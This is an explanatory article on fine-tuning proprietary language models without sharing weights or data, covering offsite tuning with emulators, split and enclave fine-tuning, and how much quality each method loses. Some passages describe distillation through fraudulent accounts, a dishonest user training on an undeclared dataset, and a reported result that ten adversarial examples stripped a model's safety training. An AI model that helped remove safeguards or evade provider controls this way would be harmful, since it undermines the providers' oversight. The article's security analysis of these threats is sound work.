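# Fine-tuning AI models without handing over their weights

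## What the user and the provider each keep

Fine-tuning adapts an existing AI model to a narrower task by training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. The model and the dataset ordinarily have to be in the same place, so either the party with the data (the user) uploads it to the company that owns the model (the provider), or the provider hands over the model. Researchers have proposed three ways to avoid this. In offsite tuning, the provider gives out a compressed, weaker stand-in for most of the model, and the user trains against that. Split fine-tuning divides the network between two machines, one on each side. Enclave fine-tuning puts the model and data together inside hardware whose own operator cannot read what it processes. All three are meant to let the user benefit from an adapted model while the provider keeps the original.

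### Weights, gradients and adapters

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by large tables of learned values and passes the result to the next layer. The learned values are the model's weights, or parameters, and the numbers passed between layers are activations. Whoever holds all the weights can run and change the model without asking anyone.

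Training sets a model's weights. A program runs an example through the layers and measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss). It then works back from the last layer to the first, calculating for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. The program nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with more examples. Fine-tuning does the same, but starts from a model that already works.

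The difficulty comes from the backward pass, because calculating the gradient for an early layer requires both the training example and the weights of every later layer.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the trained part much smaller but does not remove this requirement. The method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ gives

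$$y = Wx + BAx.$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, explains that $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged, and that after training one can add $BA$ into $W$ and run the result with no extra computation. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters but only a threefold saving in GPU memory, mostly because the frozen weights must still be in memory during training. LoRA on its own therefore doesn't help a user who lacks the base model.

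The trainable part of a model, whether a pair of LoRA matrices or a few whole layers, goes by the name of adapter.

### The two-party problem

Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, state the problem as a pair of prohibitions: the data owner cannot share the labelled training data with the model owner, and the model owner cannot share the model with the data owner. In their notation the model has weights $\Theta$ and the user has a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Direct fine-tuning looks for the change to the weights that gives the lowest loss on that dataset,

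$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(\Theta + \delta, \mathcal{D}),$$

which takes both $\Theta$ and $\mathcal{D}$. The task is to find some other change, $\Delta^*$, without the user ever holding $\Theta$ or the provider ever holding $\mathcal{D}$, such that the model with weights $\Theta + \Delta^*$ performs about as well as the one with $\Theta + \Delta$. Later work on offsite tuning, such as *GradOT* (2025), starts from the same division between a data owner and a model owner.

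Xiao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to adapt a proprietary language model to its patient records and then use it to draft medical reports. The hospital is a good example to follow through all the designs, partly because the prohibition on sharing its records is less absolute than it looks.

In the United States, at least, the law on health data does not seem to rule out uploading patient records to a provider's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the company's fine-tuning service among those that may process protected health information, if the customer has signed the required agreement and OpenAI has set up modified data retention for its account. So "cannot share" is often a decision about trust, contracts or other rules. The hospital would also have to weigh what OpenAI does with its data and how long it keeps it. According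 to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company does not train its own models on customers' data unless they opt in. By default, though, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and the stored state of a fine-tuning job until the customer deletes it, and it does not offer zero data retention for fine-tuning.

According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), a paper on private fine-tuning, organisations that decide against uploading often tune an open model on their own machines, accepting lower quality in return for control. That is the hospital's realistic alternative, so the three designs have to do better than local tuning, which is a harder test than doing better than no fine-tuning at all.

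Offsite tuning addresses only the privacy of training data. Xiao and colleagues explicitly leave privacy during use to other methods, and the provider runs the finished model. A hospital that had kept ten years of records in-house during training would therefore send current patient notes to the provider with every request for a report, unless it added separate protection.

### Parameters, capability and control

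A company that will not share its model may be protecting any of three things. It may want to keep the exact parameters secret. It may want to protect what the model can do, which a rival could reproduce with entirely different parameters. Or it may want to control who uses the model and for what, and to be able to stop them.

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop its capabilities from spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers to improve their own models. By this account, the labs needed only Claude's outputs, not its weights. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and its figures count exchanges, not how much ability was transferred. But in September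 the NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar but broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies. The provider can also lose control over how the capabilities are used. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on another's outputs can pick up its skills without its safeguards.

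Conversely, offsite tuning can give the user most of a model's layers without giving them its capability. For OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers, Xiao and colleagues made the stand-in, or emulator, by leaving out ten of the 28 middle layers. The user would receive the other 18, plus the two layers at each end that serve as the adapter, for a total of 22 of the 32 layers with their original weights. The shortened model is close to useless. After fine-tuning, it scored 27.9% on HellaSwag, a four-way multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, while the intact model scored 50.5% without fine-tuning.

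Whether that matters depends on what a recipient can do with the pieces. *Gecko* (2026), a paper on private inference, suggests that it can matter a good deal. The researchers protected only some of the neurons in a model's first two layers and exposed the rest, which no longer gave accurate results on its own. An attack that combined the exposed part with 5,000 queries to the full model was 43 to 44 percentage points more accurate than the same attack on a fully protected model. That set-up is not offsite tuning, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result is a reason not to assume that part of a model is safe to give away because it does not work alone.

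Keeping the weights secret is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling how a model is used. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an argument against restricting open models, recounts a 2024 result in which as few as ten adversarial training examples, at a cost of under $0.20 through OpenAI's hosted service, compromised a model's safety training. OpenAI kept all the weights and could still have shut the tuned model down, but it no longer controlled what that model would refuse to do.

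*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to publish weights and keep some control over them. The developer trains the model with a secret mask that selects a subset of the weights. The published model works as released, but anyone who fine-tunes it without the mask gets substantially worse results than they would from a model trained normally. The comparison covered GPT-2 and TinyLlama, both very small by current standards, so it is better evidence that a developer can keep some control without keeping the weights secret than that this particular method would hold up.

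These distinctions affect how to read claims that a design "protects the model". The privacy test in Xiao and colleagues requires the fine-tuned emulator to score below the provider's full model with the adapter plugged in, because they reason that users would otherwise be content with the emulator. This tests capability, so a design could pass and still reveal many exact parameters, or leave the provider without any way of knowing what the user had trained the adapter to do.

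### Four arrangements compared

The table compares the three designs with hosted fine-tuning, the ordinary service in which the user uploads data and the provider trains and serves the model.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Offsite tuning | Split fine-tuning | Enclave fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees the data?** | The provider | Only the user during training; the provider sees later requests | The user; the provider receives activations, and in some versions the labels | Neither the provider nor the machine's operator, if the hardware holds |
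| **Who holds the base weights?** | The provider | The provider; the user gets the adapter layers and an emulator | The provider holds most layers; the user holds the first few and sometimes the last few | The provider, with a working copy inside the enclave |
| **Who holds the adapter?** | The provider | The user, then both once the user returns it | Each side holds the part within its own layers | The enclave, unless its software releases the adapter |
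| **Who runs the finished model?** | The provider | The provider | Both, jointly | The enclave, on whichever party's machine contains it |
| **Who can stop the job?** | The provider throughout; the user can also cancel | The provider before and after training; only the user during it | Either side, by ceasing to take part | The provider, by withholding the weights; the operator, by switching off; otherwise only the enclave's own software |

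The hosted column describes a service for proprietary models. Hosting alone determines only where the training runs. Crusoe, a cloud company, hosts fine-tuning for open-weight models and returns the tuned weights as a file that customers can run anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026).

With a proprietary model, the customer gets no such file, and the provider can withdraw the tuned model after training. The user can pause or cancel a running job, as OpenAI's *Jobs* documents, but the provider decides how long fine-tuning and the tuned models stay available. According to OpenAI's deprecation schedule, customers still using its self-serve fine-tuning lose the ability to create new jobs on January 6, 2027, and a tuned model shuts down together with its base model, which for GPT-4.1 is on January 14, 2027. A hospital that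 had built its reporting on a tuned GPT-4.1 would have to move to another model, however good its adapter was. Offsite tuning would also leave the hospital dependent on the provider, because the adapter it trained does little without the provider's full model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) does not count arrangements such as split inference as open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model independently.

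The entry on labels in the split column is important because sending labels can reveal the user's data. In the simplest version, which *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two-part split, the user runs the first few layers and sends the provider both the activations and the labels, which the provider uses to calculate the loss. In many machine-learning tasks a label is a category, such as "benign" or "malignant", but a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so its labels are the training text itself, shifted by one position. A hospital fine-tuning a model on its records would therefore reveal those records by sending the labels. The U-shaped split avoids this by also placing the last layers and the loss calculation on the user's side, but this requires the provider to hand over more of its model.

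Nearly every entry in the enclave column depends on which software the hardware runs. The provider checks this through attestation, a signed hardware report that identifies the software, before it releases the weights.

### Curious users and dishonest users

How well each of these arrangements protects the weights depends on what the user is willing to do. Security researchers distinguish between participants who follow the agreed procedure but try to learn whatever they can from what they receive, and participants who break the procedure when that helps them.

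*SABLE* (2026), a system for designing circuits with a cloud language model, applies the milder assumption to the model's provider instead. The paper describes the provider as "curious-but-passive", meaning it may log every prompt, train on it or mine it years later, but does not break into the customer's computers.

Under the same assumption, a user such as a hospital would train the adapter on real patient records and return it as agreed, but would also keep a copy of the emulator to study. In split fine-tuning, a curious hospital would save the activations and gradients that the provider's machine sends back and search them for information about the layers the provider keeps hidden.

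A dishonest user has more options. The hospital, or someone using its credentials, could feed the provider's layers inputs that no patient record would produce, chosen to reveal as much as possible about the weights. It could open many accounts to get round a limit on queries, which is roughly what Anthropic alleges the three laboratories did. It could also declare one dataset and train on another, so that the adapter carries behaviour the provider would have refused to allow. This last attack undermines the provider's control over what the model is trained to do, and need not reveal any weights. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction for split fine-tuning, between attacks that use intermediate data to reconstruct private information and attacks that use the shared training process to inject malicious behaviour.

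A method that protects against a curious user may not protect against a dishonest one, and a provider selling access to strangers has to plan for both. In the original offsite-tuning experiments, Xiao and colleagues assume a cooperative user who picks the adapter that performed best with the emulator and sends it back. They acknowledge that they had not fully shown their method to be free of leaks, and leave open whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and the adapter.

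## Emulators and adapters in offsite tuning

In offsite tuning, the user works with a cruder version of the model's middle layers. Without the original layers, the user cannot calculate the exact gradient for the first layers, but the cruder version may still give a gradient that points in roughly the right direction.

### The protocol

The provider first divides the model into the first few layers ($A_1$), the long middle section ($E$) and the last few layers ($A_2$). Reading from input to output, the whole model is

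$$\mathcal{M} = A_1 \circ E \circ A_2.$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ together form the adapter. The provider compresses $E$ into the emulator, $E^*$, and sends the user $A_1$, $E^*$ and $A_2$. The user runs its examples through all three parts but updates only $A_1$ and $A_2$. A hospital would do this with patient records on its own machines, probably several times with different settings. Xiao and colleagues tried five learning rates, which control how much each update changes the weights. The user has to compare the results using the emulator because it can't test them with the real model. The user then returns the trained layers, $A_1'$ and $A_2'$, and the provider puts them around the original middle section to make the plug-in model, $A_1' \circ E \circ A_2'$.

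The emulator affects training in two places. On the forward pass it produces the activations that reach $A_2$, so $A_2$ learns to work with the output of $E^*$, which differs from that of $E$. On the backward pass, the error signal has to travel through $E^*$ to get to $A_1$. If $h_1$ stands for the activations leaving $A_1$ and $h_2$ for those leaving the emulator, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_1} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_2}\cdot\frac{\partial E^*(h_1)}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial A_1}.$$

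With the full model, the middle factor would be the derivative of $E$. The emulator therefore has to respond to small changes in its input much as $E$ would, even if its output is considerably worse.

### Three conditions that pull against each other

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The plug-in model has to beat the untuned model, to show that tuning helped. It also has to beat the tuned emulator, which is their test of the model's privacy. Finally, it should perform nearly as well as the full model would if it were fine-tuned directly.

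The last comparison mixes the effect of using an emulator with the effect of training fewer layers, and either could cause a shortfall. For OPT-1.3B, a language model with 24 layers, direct fine-tuning in these experiments updates about 1.2 billion weights, while offsite tuning updates only 201 million. Training fewer layers seems to help on some tests, where the plug-in model slightly outperforms the directly fine-tuned one. However, *FedProxy* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning across several organisations, found that offsite-tuning methods consistently fell short of ordinary centralised fine-tuning.

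Whether an emulator meets the second condition depends partly on the user's task. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method to EVA, an image model, the tuned emulator classified 99.52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the plug-in model 99.63%. A user with that task would have little reason to send the adapters back. The researchers expected harder image tasks to widen the gap, but a provider that does not know the user's task cannot tell in advance how wide it will be.

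The tension between the second and third conditions is clearest at the extremes. If the provider doesn't compress the middle section, the user trains with exact gradients and gets the best possible adapter, but also has the whole model. If the provider sends random numbers instead, the user gets nothing of value, and the adapter learns to compensate for noise that isn't in the real model. Making the middle section the user receives closer to the original generally improves both the plug-in model and the emulator.

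It does not have to improve them equally, because the second condition concerns how well the emulator predicts, while the third mostly concerns the gradients it passes back. The later methods all try to damage the predictions more than the gradients.

### Dropping layers and distilling the rest

An emulator should perform worse than the full model, whereas most compression methods try to shrink a model without making it worse. Xiao and colleagues tried pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero, and quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. With both methods, the tuned emulator performed about as well as the plug-in model. Removing whole layers gave the best plug-in results and left the tuned emulator clearly worse than the plug-in model.

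Their rule for choosing the layers spaces them evenly. If the middle section has $m$ layers, numbered from 0, and the provider wants to keep $k$ of them, it keeps the layers at positions

$$i_j = \left\lfloor j \cdot \frac{m-1}{k-1} \right\rfloor, \qquad j = 0, 1, \ldots, k-1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This always keeps the first and last layers of the middle section, which the researchers found helpful.

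For OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the adapter was the first two and last two layers, and the emulator kept eight of the 20 in between. The step is therefore $19/7$, or about 2.71, and the formula gives positions 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16 and 19. These are layers 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 22 of the whole model. With the four adapter layers, the user receives 12 of the 24 layers. In the emulator, the output of layer 3 goes straight into layer 5, the output of layer 5 into layer 8, and so on.

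The shortened stack still works to some extent because each layer in this kind of network adds a correction to the activations it receives and passes the sum on, so layer 5 gets input similar to what layer 4 would have produced. But the small mismatches accumulate across the seven gaps.

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, can repair some of the damage. The provider runs ordinary pre-training text through $A_1$ to get activations $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ and adjusts the emulator's weights to minimise the squared difference between its output and that of the original middle section:

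$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert E^*(x_i) - E(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

This happens before the provider sends anything and needs none of the user's data. It also means the emulator's weights are no longer exact copies of the originals.

Distillation improved the plug-in model but improved the emulator more. Xiao and colleagues measured this for GPT2-XL on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Distillation lowered the plug-in model's perplexity from 19.69 to 14.94 and the tuned emulator's from 30.48 to 17.64. Without distillation, the plug-in model barely improved on the untuned model's 20.44, so it met the first condition only marginally. But distillation also shrank the gap between the plug-in model and the emulator, which was supposed to protect the provider, from 10.79 to 2.70.

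Matching the outputs is also an indirect way of getting good gradients, because two functions can give similar outputs and still respond differently to a small change in the input. Training on a lot of varied text probably brings these responses closer as well, but the squared error does not directly penalize differences between them.

### Why the adapter has two ends

Xiao and colleagues split the adapter between the model's first and last layers because they wanted it to suit many tasks, and layers at different depths represent a text at different levels of abstraction. Using only the last few layers would be simpler, since the error signal would not have to pass back through the emulator. But they found that, with the same number of trainable layers, dividing them between the two ends worked significantly better than putting them all at either one. Adding more layers did little to close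 the remaining gap to direct fine-tuning, so they settled on two at each end for language models.

The user can also train LoRA matrices in those layers instead of all their weights. For OPT-1.3B, this reduced the number of trainable parameters from 201 million to 590,000 and raised the plug-in model's perplexity only from 13.15 to 13.20. The provider still has to disclose just as much.

### CRaSh and ScaleOT

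*CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), short for clustering, removing and sharing, chooses which layers to remove by finding those that do similar things, whereas even spacing treats every middle layer as equally dispensable. It runs sample text through the model, measures how similar the activations of neighbouring layers are, and merges the most similar neighbours into clusters until there are as many clusters as layers to keep. It keeps the layer at the centre of each cluster and removes the others. The kept layers then run repeatedly in place of the missing ones, which restores depth without adding weights. *CRaSh* also spreads the trainable layers evenly through the emulator instead of placing them only at its ends.

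Most of the benefit seems to come from the repetition. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the plug-in version of OPT-1.3B scored 30.2% with repeated layers and 25.2% without them, compared with 26.4% for plain even spacing. Zhang and colleagues describe the contribution of clustering alone as slight. The models may have been too small for clustering to help much. On one question-answering dataset, distinct blocks of similar layers appeared only in models of about 10 billion parameters or more, and Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models of 1.3 to 7 billion. They also report that their similarity measure was sometimes unstable.

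*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) estimates how important each layer is and replaces the less important ones with small two-step networks called harmonizers. Each harmonizer takes the replaced layer's usual input and is meant to keep the activations compatible with the next layer. The method trains the harmonizers and estimates layer importance at the same time, using general text unrelated to the user's task.

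Each layer $i$ has an importance score $s_i$. At every step, the program draws a random number for each layer from the range between 0 and $\sigma(s_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Within each of four groups of neighbouring layers, the half with the higher draws stay and harmonizers replace the other half. Important layers therefore tend to stay, but less important ones sometimes get a turn. To update the scores, the program builds three such mixed networks, measures the loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ of each on held-out text and gives it the reward

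$$r_j = e^{-\mathcal{L}_j} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3} e^{-\mathcal{L}_t}.$$

For example, if the losses were 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, the rewards would be about 0.026, 0.001 and −0.027. The original layers kept in the first network would gain importance, and those kept in the third would lose some. A layer's score rises if networks that contain it keep doing better than average.

After training, the provider puts the most important layer in each group into the adapter and replaces roughly the least important quarter of the layers with harmonizers. It can vary this proportion between users without retraining, whereas layer-drop with distillation would require retraining.

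ScaleOT also compresses some of the remaining layers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's activations separately. Yao and colleagues write each attention matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size, and discard the smaller ones. This method, called truncated singular value decomposition, gives the closest possible approximation for a given number of patterns. In their experiments, compressing the attention matrices reduced the tuned emulator's performance much faster than the plug-in model's, whereas compressing the feed-forward matrices damaged both. The researchers offer only an intuition for why this happens. They suggest that the larger patterns may be enough to give the adapter a rough direction, even if they aren't enough for good predictions.

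### GradOT's compression score

*GradOT*, from an overlapping group of authors, tries to derive the choice from the two aims themselves. It treats compression as adding a change $\delta_i$ to the weights $w_i$ of each compressed layer, so that $\hat w_i = w_i + \delta_i$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $\ell$ for those weights and $H_i$ the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, then gives

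$$\nabla_{w_i}\ell(\hat w) \approx g_i + H_i\delta_i, \qquad \ell(\hat w) \approx \ell(w) + \sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i.$$

The first expression estimates how far compression disturbs the gradient and the second how far it raises the loss. GradOT combines them into a score for each possible change,

$$\text{score}(\delta_i) = \lVert H_i\delta_i\rVert_1 - \lambda\, g_i\cdot\delta_i,$$

and chooses changes with a low score. The first term is small when the gradient stays nearly the same. The second makes the score lower still when the loss goes up, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The provider estimates the derivatives once, from 1,500 examples of public question-answering tasks, then uses the score to decide which patterns to discard from the attention matrices and which channels (matching columns and rows) to cut from the feed-forward ones. No further training follows.

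The derivation depends on several approximations, and some are hard to defend. A Taylor expansion is reliable for small changes, but cutting a channel changes each of its weights by the weight's full value. GradOT's emulators keep about 60% of the middle section's parameters for OPT-1.3B and 70% for 7-billion-parameter models. The paper says $\delta_i$ should not become too large, and the method always keeps the top 5% of attention patterns for this reason.

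A more basic problem is that $H_i\delta_i$ describes the wrong gradient. It estimates how the compressed layer's gradient would change, but that layer is frozen and nobody uses its gradient. The user needs the gradient of the *adapter*, so the score should use a mixed second derivative, which describes how the adapter's gradient changes as the emulator's weights change. Preserving each layer's gradient does not guarantee that the adapter's is preserved, although the paper argues from the chain rule that it ultimately will be. The paper also says that calculating the effect through all the layers at once would take too much memory. In a toy loss $\ell = aw$, with one adapter weight $a$ and one emulator weight $w$, the second derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, so the first term of the score is zero for any change to $w$. But the gradient for $a$ is $w$, so changing $w$ by $\delta$ also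 changes that gradient by $\delta$.

GradOT's estimate of the loss leaves out the next term in the expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^{\top}H_i\delta_i$. Training drives a model's gradient towards zero on text like its training data, and when the gradient is near zero, the omitted term often matters more than the one GradOT keeps. Including it would not help much, though, because the first part of the score favours changes for which $H_i\delta_i$ is close to zero, and these make the omitted term small too. That leaves the slope $g_i$, which need not be zero on question-answering tasks, so there is some room to raise the loss while keeping the gradient, but perhaps not a lot.

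GradOT also estimates the second derivatives from products of first derivatives, one weight matrix at a time. This makes the calculation practical, but it leaves out interactions between layers and tends to be most accurate when the model already predicts the data well. The objective is defined by losses after the user has trained the adapter, while the score is calculated from measurements made before training starts. The privacy term also has the wrong sign in the printed objective, so minimising it would make the emulator better, but the sign is correct in the later equations.

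In an appendix, the loss estimate stays within 0.02 of the actual loss when random noise is added to OPT-1.3B's middle layers. This is weaker support than it appears, because adding random noise is not like cutting channels and the test does not cover the gradient estimate.

The experiments give the score some support that its derivation does not. When the researchers compressed either part of the layers without the score, the gap between the plug-in model and the tuned emulator narrowed on two of three test sets and widened slightly on the third. Results for $\lambda$ are mixed. On OpenBookQA, raising $\lambda$ from zero to the default for the attention matrices widened the gap from 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points. For the feed-forward matrices, the gap widened only from 3.4 to 3.8 points, because the plug-in model lost almost as much as the emulator. The test has 500 questions, so 0.4 points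 is two answers. The score is probably best treated as a useful rule of thumb.

### Whether a loss gap measures secrecy

In *LLEOT*, Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing emulators are still too capable on their own. Their method, loss landscape elevation, enforces a fixed margin between the emulator's loss and the original model's. A loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, in this case the weights of the adapter, which the user will change.

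In the ideal case, with $\theta$ for the adapter's weights and $c$ for the margin,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emulator}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}(\theta) + c.$$

A constant margin between the two models' losses has zero gradient, so training would move the adapter in exactly the same direction with either model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a margin of $c$ multiplies it by $e^c$. The idea is attractive because it combines worse predictions with aligned gradients, and Zhong and colleagues claim both effects as theoretical results. The margin has to stay nearly constant wherever training takes the adapter. If it held only at the starting point, it would guarantee nothing about the gradient even there, since two loss surfaces can be $c$ apart at one point and slope in different directions.

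Even a large gap in loss between the emulator and the full model would not show that the model's parameters or capability were protected. Suppose a provider adds one meaningless entry to the vocabulary of its full model and assigns it 90% of the probability at every step. Every real word-piece keeps a tenth of its former probability, so the loss on real text rises by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and perplexity rises tenfold. The rise is the same for every setting of the adapter, so the gradients don't change. Judged by loss alone, this is an ideal emulator, but the user has received every weight and can restore the full model by deleting the extra entry and scaling the other probabilities back up. No one would build an emulator this way, and LLEOT is designed to protect parameters as well as capability.

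A multiple-choice test would mostly expose this trick, because the ranking of the answers would hardly change. But gaps in accuracy depend on what the user does with the emulator. According to Zhang and colleagues, CRaSh's emulator for OPT-6.7B, which repeats layers, scored 43.4% on HellaSwag, while the evenly spaced emulator scored 27.9% with the same number of distinct layers, 22. The two also differ in which layers they keep and which they train, so repeating layers doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, a user given the plain version could also try repeating its layers or training the frozen ones.

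The tuned emulator's score is therefore a lower limit on the performance a recipient can get from the emulator, but a provider that wants to protect its model needs an upper limit.

### Correcting the adapter, or doing without one

In all these methods the user trains the adapter against one network and the provider runs it in another. *EMLoC* (Lin et al., 2025) addresses that mismatch in a setting where the weights aren't secret. The user has the full model and enough memory to run it, but not enough to fine-tune it, even with LoRA. The user compresses the model into an emulator, trains LoRA matrices on the emulator, and then adjusts them to compensate for the difference between the two networks before attaching them to the full model. This cut memory use for fine-tuning by about half on vision-language models, and the researchers applied it to models of up to 38 billion parameters. A provider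 in offsite tuning holds both the emulator and the original, so it could in principle make a similar correction when the hospital returns its adapter.

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning, two closely related methods from 2023 and 2024, do not transfer an adapter at all. The user fine-tunes a separate small model and applies the resulting change to the large model's output. Before a language model picks the next word-piece, it gives every candidate $t$ a score, and these scores determine the probabilities. The combined score is

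$$s(t) = s_{\text{large}}(t) + \big[s_{\text{small, tuned}}(t) - s_{\text{small}}(t)\big].$$

The part in brackets is what the small model learned from fine-tuning, with its general weaknesses removed as far as possible. Suppose the hospital's large model gives "benign" a score of 2 and "malignant" a score of 1. The small model scored both words at 1 before tuning and scores them at 0.5 and 2.5 afterwards. The changes are −0.5 and +1.5, so the combined scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and "malignant" becomes the more likely word without any change to the large model's weights.

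This avoids having to design an emulator, because the user receives no layers of the large model. But the two models need vocabularies that are the same or can be matched, and the change has to be useful to a model that may already know what the small one had to learn. Generating each word-piece requires running the large model and both small ones. The scores also have to be brought together in one place. If the provider sends its scores to the hospital, it reveals far more about the model at each step than the chosen word would. The hospital could instead send its small models or their scores to the provider, but that would disclose something about its training data.

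Other researchers have the user return only a piece of text. Yao and colleagues describe a 2024 approach in which a small model uses the private data to write a prompt for the large one, but they note that getting good performance this way remains difficult.

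## How much quality offsite tuning loses

A plug-in model's score is hard to interpret without the untuned model's score and the score that direct fine-tuning would have reached. If the untuned model gets 40% of a test right and direct fine-tuning raises that to 50%, a plug-in score of 45% achieves half of the possible gain. If direct fine-tuning only reaches 46%, the same 45% achieves five-sixths of it.

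### The share of the tuning gain kept

To put results on a common scale, one can divide the improvement from offsite tuning by the improvement from direct fine-tuning:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{plug-in score} - \text{untuned score}}{\text{directly fine-tuned score} - \text{untuned score}}.$$

A share of 0% means the adapter did not improve the full model, and 100% means using an emulator did not reduce quality. The share can also be negative or exceed 100%.

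*GradOT* gives the fullest comparison on a single model, with scores for OPT-1.3B on eight question-answering tests. The untuned model averages 42.5% and the directly fine-tuned one 49.9%, a gain of 7.4 points. The original method, with evenly spaced layers and a distilled emulator, averages 49.0%, a gain of 6.5 points, or 88% of the gain from direct fine-tuning. Without distillation, the average drops to 46.5%, which is 54% of the gain from direct fine-tuning when measured from the untuned model.

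| Emulator for OPT-1.3B | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Share kept, all eight tests | Share kept, WebQuestions | Share kept, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing, no distillation | 43.2% | 46.5% | 54% | 63% | 46% |
| CRaSh | 43.6% | 48.4% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| Even spacing, distilled | 46.6% | 49.0% | 88% | 81% | 94% |
| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 99% | 92% | 105% |
| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 100% | 89% | 111% |

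With this many questions, chance alone would typically move an eight-test average by about 0.4 points, or 5 percentage points of the share. The order of the last two rows is therefore not meaningful, but the loss from skipping distillation is much larger than chance would typically produce.

The rows also differ in how much of the model the user receives. GradOT's emulator keeps about 60% of the middle section's parameters, while the distilled one keeps eight of 20 layers, or 40%. Some of GradOT's advantage may come from giving the user more of the model.

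Shares above 100% are a reason to check the direct fine-tuning scores used to calculate them. The scores in *GradOT* and ScaleOT match, to the decimal, those that Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, so all three papers measure their losses against the same figures. Yao and colleagues suggest that the plug-in model can beat direct fine-tuning because training only the important layers converges better. Another possibility is that the 2023 baseline was not especially good. It appears to train all 1.2 billion weights, and one of the tests, ARC-Challenge, has only about 1,100 training examples.

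An ablation in *GradOT*, an experiment that removes one component at a time, supports the same conclusion. With some feed-forward channels cut from the emulator, the plug-in model scored 34.0% on OpenBookQA, while the row for an uncompressed middle section shows 31.4%. Cutting channels is unlikely to give the adapter better gradients than the real model would. The uncompressed row should come from training the same four layers against the intact middle section, which would isolate the loss caused by the emulator, but its scores are identical to the 2023 figures for direct fine-tuning. A proper control would probably have scored higher, which would lower the shares in the table.

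### WebQuestions and WikiText

The questions in WebQuestions have short factual answers, such as the name of the Dominican Republic's currency. Direct fine-tuning raises OPT-1.3B's score on it from 4.6% to 31.2%, which accounts for 45% of the total gain across all eight tests. A method's average therefore largely reflects how well it does on WebQuestions.

The original method does worse on this task with GPT2-XL. Direct fine-tuning raises that model's score from 1.5% to 26.4%, and offsite tuning raises it to 19.9%, which is 74% of the gain. Xiao and colleagues describe the losses against full fine-tuning as slight, but a 6.5-point loss is hard to call slight. The tuned emulator scored 18.9% by itself, so a user with this task would gain one point by sending the adapter back to the model's owner.

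On other tests, direct fine-tuning hardly improves the model, so the share of that gain that offsite tuning keeps is mostly noise. For GPT2-XL on HellaSwag, direct fine-tuning adds 0.7 points and offsite tuning adds 1.6, a share of 229%.

*GradOT* reports that every method beats both the untuned model and its own tuned emulator, which is true of the averages but not of every test. Without distillation, the plug-in version of OPT-1.3B scored slightly below the untuned model on ARC-Challenge (23.0% against 23.5%) and HellaSwag, and slightly below its own emulator on WebQuestions.

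It is also unclear how much of the WebQuestions gain reflects new knowledge. Untuned LLaMA-13B scores 0.0% on the test, but a model of that size surely knows some of the answers. The test therefore probably accepts only answers in a particular form, and tuning teaches that form. Learning a format is useful, for example to a hospital with a fixed template for its reports, but a format may be easier to teach through an emulator than the judgement that goes into the reports.

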